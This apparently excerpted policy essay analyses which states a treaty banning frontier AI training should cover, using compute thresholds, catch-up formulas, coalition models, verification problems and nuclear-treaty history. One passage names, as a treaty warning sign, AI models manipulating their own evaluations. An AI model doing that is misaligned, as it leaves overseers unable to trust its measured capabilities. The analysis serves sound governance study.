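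Jurisdiction over a developer also does not guarantee control of its hardware. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, and the owner's government can have more influence than the user's. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

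The rest of the supply chain shows the same difference between where companies are based and where the work takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity proves that a government controls the activity.

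### The ability to reach the frontier in time

A ban has to account for what states could do next, so a forward-looking test fits its purpose best. This test is also the hardest to apply because it requires a forecast.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from Germany, but Germany's public supercomputer, Jupiter, has 24,000 AI chips. If each chip performed like an H100 at half capacity, Jupiter could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days and 10^26 in about three months. The European Union also plans five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. On the same assumptions, each Gigafactory could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days.

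Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI systems alone. They cite projections that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A state would have to keep paying for new clusters to stay competitive.

But Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries could succeed together. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a joint project could share the fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues advocate such a project, so their optimism deserves some caution. Still, their argument reveals a flaw in any test that assesses states one at a time, because France, Germany, Canada and Japan might each fail it even though a partnership among them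 would pass.

The time limit is also a political choice. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Drafters choosing between "able within two years" and "able within five" would face a similar difficulty.

### How far behind other developers are

Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the capabilities of American ones, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to rented chips and American companies make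 their models harder to copy.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. But a gap in points is a poor measure of a gap in time, especially when the leading scores cluster near the top of a scale.

Rankings are even less stable. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A rule that admitted the home states of the top five models could have admitted China in July and dropped it by mid-September.

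There is less evidence about countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues describe Mistral's performance as below the frontier but comparable to it, at lower cost. Poleg, using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. European developers may be closer to the frontier in capability than in compute, but a state would need both to lead.

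The lag of open-weight models matters to every state, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or about 8 points on the ECI. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Such discrepancies arise partly because capabilities jump when companies release new models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the measured lag depends on whether one compares a follower with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models.

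Even at seven months, the figure does not distinguish between having a capable system and being able to train one. A government with enough chips to run a large open-weight model can have a system less than a year behind the best without having trained anything. Most states might pass a test based on possession, but very few would pass one based on the ability to train such a system from scratch.

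### Fixed and relative thresholds

A threshold can be fixed at one number, such as 10^25 FLOP, or it can be relative and rise with the largest training run so far. A relative threshold might cover every run within a factor of ten of the largest.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed fixed and relative compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected the growth of total AI compute and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. They expect the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP to grow from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (a 90 percent interval), and the number above 10^26 FLOP to grow from two to between 45 and 148. They expect the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay much steadier, at a median of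 14 to 16 new models a year.

These are counts of models, and one company can release several. But the list of states should also grow, because each year more developers can obtain a given amount of compute.

A relative threshold would keep the membership small, but it would measure how a state compares with the leaders instead of how dangerous its systems are. Suppose a system trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous. Once the leaders have reached 10^28, a test that covers only states within a factor of ten of them would exclude a state training at 10^26, even though its system is as dangerous as before.

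A successful ban would also remove the relative threshold's main advantage. Once the leaders halt, the largest training run stops growing, so a threshold tied to it becomes fixed, and more and more states would cross it.

### How quickly a follower catches up

States can approach the frontier without buying any chips, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute they need. Suppose the leader used an amount of compute *C* to reach some level of capability, and a follower has *R* times less, or *C*/*R*. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the requirement is *C*/*g*^*t*. The follower catches up when this equals *C*/*R*, so

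*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

The value of *g* is uncertain, so it is worth trying a wide range. The table gives the years a follower would need.

| Follower's compute | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times less | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 times less | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times less | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A follower with a tenth of another's compute needs less than ten times as long to catch up. At *g* = 6, a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute is only about two years and four months behind a state with a sixteenth of it.

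The formula leaves out growth in the follower's own compute. If that compute grows by a factor *a* each year, the time needed to close the gap falls to ln *R* / ln(*ag*). World AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A follower that kept pace would close a hundredfold gap in 2.0 years at *g* = 3, instead of 4.2. China's compute may grow more slowly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects it to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. At that rate, the same gap would take about 2.6 years to close.

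These numbers can be checked against another paper from the same think tank. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which would imply a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not learn from the outputs of American models. Closing a sixteenfold gap in 13 months requires a combined factor of about 13 a year from new hardware and algorithmic progress. If new hardware contributed a factor of 3.3, *g* would be about 4. If it contributed nothing, *g* would be about 13. A single observed lag is therefore consistent with very different rates of algorithmic progress.

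The Chinese lag is about six and a half months, half what the compute gap implies. The think tank attributes the difference to this kind of learning, known as distillation. Hardware and algorithms alone would explain the shorter lag only if their combined factor were about 170 a year. A value of *g* inferred from how fast followers catch up can therefore include a good deal of copying, and would then overstate how fast they could progress on their own.

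A ban would probably lower *g* by ending the flow of new frontier models to copy and, in the MIRI draft, by restricting research. If *g* fell to 1.5 and the follower gained no hardware, a hundredfold gap would take more than 11 years to close. But a treaty that admitted only today's capable states could not restrict research in the states it left out.

The formula also doesn't account for skilled staff or data, and a shortage of either might hold back a state that had enough compute. It gives the time a follower would need to match a system the leaders have already built. If the dangerous level lies beyond today's frontier, the follower would need longer to reach it.

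### How long a list would stay correct

For a follower with 16 to 100 times less compute than the leader, and *g* between 3 and 16, the formula gives one to four years to match today's best systems without new chips. If the follower's hardware grows at the world rate, the range falls to between about eight months and two years. A list of states able to match today's best systems would therefore probably omit at least one capable state within about two years, unless the treaty itself slowed the followers.

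In January 2026, Our World in Data listed 17 countries and territories that had a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. By August it had added Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. Some of that growth may reflect late data entry, but a treaty's administrators would also have to work with late data.

A list written into the treaty, like the 44 states whose ratification the nuclear test ban treaty requires, would be hard to correct. Reviewing the list every year would help, because a review could identify a state that was building large data centres, which take time to build and are difficult to hide. A review would be less reliable at detecting advances in algorithms, secret training runs and rented compute. Epoch AI's methods may already miss secretive models, and a government planning to overtake the members would have a strong reason to conceal its work. Even if a review correctly identified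 a capable state, the finding would not bind that state to the treaty.

Drafters could instead list every state that might become capable before the next few reviews. The formula shows how long that list would be. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, if its 72 percent share applies to Stanford HAI's world total. Suppose a state's compute relative to the US total is a fair guide to the training runs it could attempt. With *g* = 3 and no new hardware, a state could close a 243-fold gap in five years, so the list would need to include every state with at least about 50,000 H100-equivalents today. If followers' hardware also grew 3.3-fold a year, the threshold would fall to about 130 H100-equivalents, which cost around $4 million.

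If *g* fell to 1.5 and followers gained no chips, the cut-off would rise to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and probably only the United States and China would exceed it. A short list could then stay correct for five years, but only because someone was controlling chips and research in every state not on it.

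## How far a treaty among the few leading states would work

A list of capable states would probably go out of date within about two years. A treaty among the states on it could still be worthwhile if they could conclude it sooner and hold each other to stricter terms than a larger group could.

### What a small group finds easier

Two governments have one bilateral relationship to settle, nine have 36, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. A conference can settle many of these at once, but each additional government still brings its own demands and has to get its own legislature to approve the result.

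Inspection is also easier when a treaty covers only the few leading states. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so inspectors with access to only those two countries could monitor most of it.

A small group can also amend its rules faster, which matters because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes too high. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If the parties took two years to agree on an amendment, their threshold would by then be nine times too high. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2.

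The remaining advantage of a treaty among a few states is that it can require more of its members. Governments that care little about a problem tend to hold out for weak rules, and a treaty that needs their signatures ends up close to what they will accept. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, give the example of the 2000 climate summit in The Hague, where the United States wanted many countries to accept modest obligations, while the European Union wanted deeper changes from industrial countries and leniency for developing ones.

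Fast amendment requires that few states hold a veto, but the treaty can still have many members. The MIRI draft achieves this by leaving amendments to an Executive Council, however many states join. The cost of inspection depends more on how many members have chips than on how many members there are. Only the argument from depth depends on the number of members itself.

### Three conjectures and how they fared

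In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat institutions as tools that states design to solve particular problems. They distinguish the number of states that matter to a problem from the membership of the institution. Technology, geography and earlier political decisions determine the number, while negotiators choose the membership. Leaving a capable state out of a treaty therefore reduces its membership but not the number of states that matter to the problem.

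One conjecture is that membership gets narrower as enforcement gets harder. In a large group, each state can hope that the others will do the enforcing, and one persistent violator can ruin the arrangement for everyone. In an example borrowed from other work, three states share a treaty, and whenever the third cheats, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.

They also expect narrower membership when states are unsure of each other's intentions. A demanding entry requirement then screens out states that mean to cheat, because they will find it too burdensome to join, while an easy one reveals little about a state's intentions. NATO, for example, makes candidates meet political and military conditions, and the World Trade Organization makes them change their trade rules.

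Disputes over how to divide the gains, however, are a reason for wider membership. When there are only two states and each cares about its position relative to the other, one's gain is the other's loss. In a larger group, each state worries less about any single rival, and more trades are possible.

Other scholars then compared these conjectures with eight case studies. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, report that the conjecture about enforcement failed in all three studies that examined it, though two of those results were qualified. The studies supported the conjectures about intentions and about dividing the gains. The enforcement conjecture failed partly because international institutions rarely expel members, and partly because exclusion makes no sense when the outsider is causing the problem. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands,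 a clean-river treaty without Germany does nothing for the Dutch.

Eight studies are a small sample, and the contributors chose which conjectures to address. Still, frontier training looks a lot like river pollution, because a capable state excluded from the treaty can still harm its members, just as an upstream state can harm those downstream.

Doubt about states' intentions is a better-supported reason to restrict membership, and it applies to the United States and China. But it calls for a demanding entry requirement rather than a closed list of members. The World Trade Organization, for example, will consider any government prepared to meet its conditions. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors would be demanding for a state with many chips, but a state with none could easily agree to it, so its agreement would be weak evidence of what it would do if it acquired some.

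### A model with one leading state

Stone and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to small groups. In their model, one leading state and several smaller ones can contribute to a public good in each of infinitely many rounds. The leader chooses the members of a coalition and demands the same effort *a* from each. A member of size *w* then adds *w*·*a*^β to the total at a cost of *a*^γ, where β is less than 1 and γ is greater than 1. Every state benefits from the total, including those that contributed nothing.

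The same effort costs every member the same, but a large member produces more with it. No state in the model is large enough to gain by contributing alone. The coalition holds together only because the leader threatens to stop the whole project for *T* rounds if anyone shirks. A member contributes only if

*w* ≥ [(1 − δ^(*T*+1))·*a*^(γ−β) − (δ − δ^(*T*+1))·*S*] / (1 − δ),

where *S* is the combined size of the leader and its coalition, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that states give to the next round relative to the present one. The right-hand side rises with *a*. The more the leader demands, the larger a state has to be before it is worth contributing, so the smaller states drop out.

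A larger leader demands more. Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds in which the other states had a combined size of 2 and the leader's size varied from 0.65 to 1. The table gives the average results at each end of that range.

| Other states | Leader's size | Effort demanded | Coalition's share of the other states' combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly small | 0.65 | 1.80 | 44% |
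| Many, mostly small | 1 | 2.86 | 32% |
| Fewer and larger | 0.65 | 5.04 | 62% |
| Fewer and larger | 1 | 7.40 | 54% |

This is the best theoretical support for a narrow treaty with strict terms, but adding members does not always require looser terms. In one of their worked examples, the leader can demand more with every member it adds, because a larger coalition produces more and so gives each member more to lose if the project stops.

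The model also assumes that contributions add up, so a state that stays out slightly reduces the total but can't undo what the members have achieved. If preventing superintelligence is a weakest-link good, one outsider can undo it, and the members could not compensate by restraining themselves more strictly.

The punishment also fits a ban poorly, because withholding the public good for a few rounds would mean resuming frontier training. A leader that believed such training might kill everyone could hardly make that threat credible. If it carried out the threat, it might not be able to undo the training afterward.

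### What members can withhold

Stone and colleagues also consider a leader that can spend resources to stop non-contributors from enjoying the good. The leader does so if exclusion takes few enough resources, and larger leaders do so more readily. But no reasonable amount of resources could exclude non-contributors from a stable climate, and members of a ban likewise cannot withhold the safety it provides from non-members.

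Access to chips is different because suppliers can sell to one country and refuse another. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap with the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting China's access to chips and these tools, but the technical point does not depend on its motives.

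Members could therefore offer chips to states that accept the ban and refuse them to the rest. In the model, excluding states this way widens the coalition. Outsiders get nothing, so every state chooses to contribute, and the leader no longer has to trade breadth for depth. The power to withhold chips is thus an argument for a treaty that other states can join. Under capability-limited membership, most governments would not be able to earn chips by accepting the ban.

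Access to chips is a weaker reward for joining if a state makes its own, as China increasingly does, or already has a large stock. It also appeals only to governments that want chips for purposes the ban allows, such as running existing models. A government set on frontier training would gain nothing by joining, because the ban would not let it use the chips for that.

### A pair of rivals

In a small group, which states join matters at least as much as how many. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China. Its guess is that a halt by the United States alone would cause a delay of around six months, and a joint halt a delay of a couple of years. It cites a comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. If the guesses are right, Chinese participation would make the delay about four times as long. Without China, the delay would stay at around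 six months no matter which other countries joined, even Britain, France and Japan together, unless they helped to slow China down.

A treaty between only the United States and China would leave out developers in every other country and much of the hardware industry. Neither government has jurisdiction over ASML's factories in the Netherlands or TSMC's in Taiwan, although Washington has influence over both companies. The two governments therefore could not be sure of keeping chips from anyone else by themselves.

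Scher and colleagues intend a treaty between the two powers only as the start of a universal one. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states or suppress dangerous development there. The two would have roughly a couple of years to bring in the next developers.

The dispute over relative gains is also sharpest between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", while Chinese officials worry that a slowdown would preserve that lead. Both concerns are reasonable, because a halt would stop the United States from extending its lead and China from closing it. In theory, adding members would soften a two-sided contest, but that may not work here, since many of the plausible additions are American allies and Beijing might count them on the American side.

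### A coalition of allies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would begin with democracies. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that governments should be able to block the release of powerful models that fail independent tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, the international half of the essay proposes that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation would be a longer-term aspiration.

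Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He would start with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinate companies in democracies, and only then seek coordination with governments such as China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that he does not propose to halt training, but drafters of a ban on frontier training could still adopt his coalition's membership.

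The plan depends on the democracies' lead, which Amodei wants to keep as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. It is possible to work out how much room a lead gives. Suppose the members are ahead by *L* months of progress and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal pace, while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after *t* months, when *L* + *st* = *t*, so

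*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*).

If a treaty's members slow down while a country outside it keeps its pace, the delay they gain by the time that country catches up equals their original lead, however sharply they slow. China has trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a coalition without China halved its pace, China would catch up in 14 months. If the coalition stopped completely, China would catch up in seven. In both cases, the frontier would then be only seven months behind where it would have been without the treaty.

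Amodei hopes for more than that. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. To gain that much time, the coalition has to slow China as well, which helps explain why he also backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. If those measures cut China's pace by a quarter, the coalition could run at half speed for 28 months and gain 14 months. A slowdown would also leave China with fewer new American models to learn from, though that effect is hard to measure.

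A coalition of democracies would have a much firmer grip on the supply of chips than the United States and China alone, because it could include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Anthropic argues that democracies already hold a substantial lead in compute, largely because of companies based in those countries and the United States. The members would also have less reason to doubt each other's intentions. But the coalition would exclude China, which has the second most advanced AI developers and a growing chip industry, as well as Saudi Arabia and other non-democracies that are building data centres. China's absence is the main gap, and Amodei acknowledges it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

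Ryan objects that a closed group can neither verify compliance nor achieve legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, some of which are in countries the members don't trust. Governments are also more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. He points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system were meant for rivals as well as friends, and that many developing countries are badly exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics.

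Ryan's two objections support different memberships. The need to inspect dangerous places is a strong reason to include China and a few other capable states but a weak reason to include countries with hardly any chips, whereas legitimacy is a reason to include everyone. Broad participation also doesn't guarantee success. In one of Ryan's own examples, negotiators spent a decade on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

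China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper also accused him of trying to exclude China from global AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the Chinese government sees calls to slow AI development as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

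That suspicion is a problem for Amodei's plan, because his coalition would widen its lead over China before asking China to join an agreement that might fix that lead in place. The Chinese government might accept if it expected to lose the race anyway, since a halt would stop the gap from growing. But if it expected to catch up, perhaps with its own chips, it would have good reason to wait.

### Checking a rival without trusting it

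A serious objection to any treaty that includes both powers is that neither could tell whether the other was complying. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also say that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the hardware, because methods of checking it remotely are at an early stage. Better algorithms would be harder to find than chips, which are numerous and easy to recognise. An algorithm can exist in a few people's heads, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

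Even a willing government would have trouble answering an inspector's questions now. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Each government would need to learn what its own developers are doing before it could assure the other that they are complying.

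In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) agrees that perfect verification is impossible but denies that a pact needs it. She is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and governments routinely cooperate in that field without trusting each other. In her view, the parties only have to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is in each side's interest.

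Her argument can be put as a simple inequality. If a state would gain *V* from cheating successfully and lose *F* if the other side caught it in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is at least

*V* / (*V* + *F*).

A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain and the penalty are equal, but it takes 90 percent when the gain is nine times the penalty. The formula doesn't include trust, which supports Wagman's point. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would put the gain, *V*, very high, and anyone's ability to punish the United States or China is limited. Such a government might cheat even if it was likely to get caught.

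A government's beliefs about the danger then become decisive. If it expects an uncontrolled system to kill its own population, it has nothing to gain from building one in secret, so its *V* is zero or negative. Wagman therefore wants the two countries to start from the catastrophes that neither wants and set aside their disagreements about privacy, censorship and military use. But they would also have to agree on how likely those catastrophes are. Two governments can both dread losing control of AI and still disagree about whether the next training run might cause it.

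Wagman would have the leading states negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself or models manipulating their own evaluations, and would slow or pause specified work when these appeared. This would be easier for governments to sign than a permanent ban because it requires less of them, but it would be harder to verify. An inspector can count chips from outside a company's research programme, but has to see inside it to find out how much research the company's AI is doing. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators inside companies don't solve this problem between rival states.

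Other specialists would put off a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want the two governments to exchange testing methods and keep the talks separate from arms control. In CBS News, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested "AI safety in parallel", with each country reducing risks for its own security whatever the other does. Because neither country would be relying on the other's restraint, both proposals avoid the verification problem, but they also would not stop a race. They could still give officials practice in describing dangerous capabilities to each other, which a ban would require.

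### The test ban that France and China ignored

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Even this small group had been negotiating about tests, on and off, since 1958, though it completed the treaty text in ten days in July 1963. The three governments succeeded that year because they gave up on banning underground explosions, for which they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

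The small group therefore agreed to less than it had set out to, in large part because of distrust. Its members kept testing underground, and each superpower carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The treaty was open to all states, and more than a hundred signed, but France and China refused. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and carried out 22 atmospheric tests in all, the last in October 1980. France conducted more than 40 in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974, then moved its testing underground.

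Even so, the treaty largely achieved its environmental purpose. French and Chinese explosions account for less than a tenth of the power released in all atmospheric tests, and radioactive fallout declined after the largest testers stopped. Because fallout from each test adds to the total, restraint by the largest testers brought most of the benefit. The treaty did much less to prevent harm that one determined state could cause alone, which is the kind a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent. China still became a nuclear power, and atmospheric testing helped it develop a thermonuclear bomb by 1967.

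### The missile treaty that China never joined

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had even fewer members and required much more of them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country could inspect the other's sites until 2001. These cuts and inspections went further than sceptics of US-China verification would expect from two rivals that deeply distrusted each other.

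In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its launchers in Romania. NATO's members backed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

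China had meanwhile built up a large force of such missiles, which it was free to do because it had not joined the treaty. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated it if China had been a member. President Trump named China as well as Russia when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw from the treaty.

Vladimir Putin also complained in 2007 that several countries near Russia had missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. That autumn Russia and the United States jointly invited other states to take on the treaty's obligations, but no state with a large missile force did. By then those states had been building their forces for years, and Russia and the United States had already destroyed the missiles they might have bargained with.

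However, the missiles of other countries don't explain why Russia cheated instead of withdrawing openly on six months' notice, as the United States later did. By violating the treaty in secret, Russia could have the missile while the United States went without. That temptation would have existed even if China had been a party. Inspections had also lapsed by the time Russia tested the missile, which made cheating easier.

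Russia's violation was therefore probably the main cause of the treaty's end, and China's absence a secondary one. China's absence mainly affected the American response, because China's growing arsenal across the Pacific gave the United States less to lose by leaving and less reason to spend years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. China's missiles took about three decades to have that effect. If Scher and colleagues are right about the next developer after China, a treaty between Washington and Beijing to halt frontier training might come under the same pressure in a couple of years.

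## Whether exclusion encourages development outside the treaty

China had its own reasons to build its missile force, and would probably have built it even without the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A training ban could have a worse effect if its limits on members gave outsiders new reasons or means to train dangerous systems. Climate economists call this problem carbon leakage, as when a carbon tax in one country causes steel production to move to another.

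### States left out and states that refuse

A state can be outside a treaty because it declined an invitation or because it never received one. The treaty binds neither, although a state that has signed but not yet ratified has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. An uninvited state cannot take on this duty because it cannot sign.

Governments that refuse to join and governments that were never invited differ more in their motives than in their legal positions. A government that refuses may want to train frontier systems, object to foreign inspectors or be waiting for a better offer, and members can influence its decision by changing the terms. An uninvited government may never have wanted to train such systems and may have been willing to promise not to. Under capability-limited membership, it can join only by becoming able to train them. Members would also struggle to justify penalties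 against it, because they had not let it make that promise.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase in dangerous development outside the treaty divided by the reduction inside it. If *O* is the amount outside and *I* the amount inside, it equals

(*O* with the treaty − *O* without it) / (*I* without the treaty − *I* with it).

Both comparisons are between two scenarios for the same year. Comparing the year before a treaty with the year after would wrongly attribute to the treaty growth that would have happened anyway.

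Suppose a ban would cut members' dangerous training runs from 100 a year to none, while outsiders' runs would rise from 4 to 14. The leakage rate is 10 percent, and the world total falls by 87 percent. That would be a success for greenhouse gases, but it looks much worse if a single system is enough for catastrophe. If each run has an independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table takes *p* to be 1 percent.

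| | Runs a year inside | Runs a year outside | Chance of catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 4 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Ban, no leakage | 0 | 4 | 4% | 33% |
| Ban, leakage of 10% | 0 | 14 | 13% | 76% |
| Ban, leakage of −2% | 0 | 2 | 2% | 18% |

A leakage rate of 10 percent more than doubles the risk over a decade. The rate can be negative, as in the last row, if a ban makes outsiders train less.

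The number of training runs matters less if danger depends on how capable a system is. Drafters would then need to estimate how soon the most advanced project outside the treaty could reach a dangerous level of capability.

Excluding a state can do harm even when leakage is low. For example, a near-frontier state might carry out ten dangerous runs a year without a treaty, six if the treaty excluded it and none if it could join. If it is excluded, its leakage is negative because the treaty has cut its runs by four a year, but membership would have prevented the other six as well. If the state would have refused an invitation, excluding it may have done no harm.

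### How a ban could push work outside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has listed ways non-parties could harm its proposed coalition. Most apply to uninvited states as well as to those that refuse to join.

A company whose next training run becomes illegal at home can move its staff and money to a country where the run is still legal. The MIRI draft's ban on assisting such work abroad applies only to people over whom a member has authority. Under a treaty limited to the United States and China, an Indian or French researcher in California could go home and continue the work. Many could, since most of the leading AI researchers have ties to other countries. Abecassis and colleagues already want to "call home" such people to a joint frontier project, and a ban with closed membership would help them recruit. If the home countries belonged to the treaty, these researchers would have fewer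 places to continue the work legally.

In other fields, controls on goods have not stopped expertise from spreading. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, refers to dozens of cases in which transferred know-how helped a state's missile programme.

A member government could also cheat by paying for a laboratory on a non-party's territory, where the treaty gives inspectors no right of entry. Chinese companies already rent computing capacity in Malaysia, so much of the necessary infrastructure exists. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026, export controls still allowed users in a restricted country to rent chips in data centres elsewhere if they were not themselves under sanctions. Suspicion alone would do damage, because an honest member could not prove that it had no laboratory abroad.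 A closed membership makes this worse by leaving most of the world's territory uninspected. The MIRI team adds that members would have to pay to monitor even harmless non-parties.

Companies outside the treaty could also take customers from members' companies, because the outsiders would not have to pay for compliance. The MIRI team fears that the companies losing business would lobby their governments not to join. Sales shifted in a similar way when the United States restricted its sales of chipmaking equipment to China and exports of such equipment from the European Union and Japan rose. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar controls, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. The MIRI team also argues that states with few chips could not run high-end models at competitive prices. If so, only outsiders that already have large data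 centres could win much business.

Avoiding dependence is a more political motive. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes the "dependency dilemma" of states that don't build frontier AI. If they rely on foreign systems, others can cut them off, and if they use less AI, they may fall behind. Exclusion from a treaty would add to this worry, because the members would keep the best existing models and decide who could use them.

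Reserving membership for states with advanced AI also encourages other states to develop it. A government that wanted a vote, a share of the benefits or a hearing would have reason to train a model above the qualifying level, or to make a credible start on one. Even if it did not want superintelligence, its programme would increase the number of people and the amount of hardware close to being able to produce it.

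### How a ban could slow outsiders down

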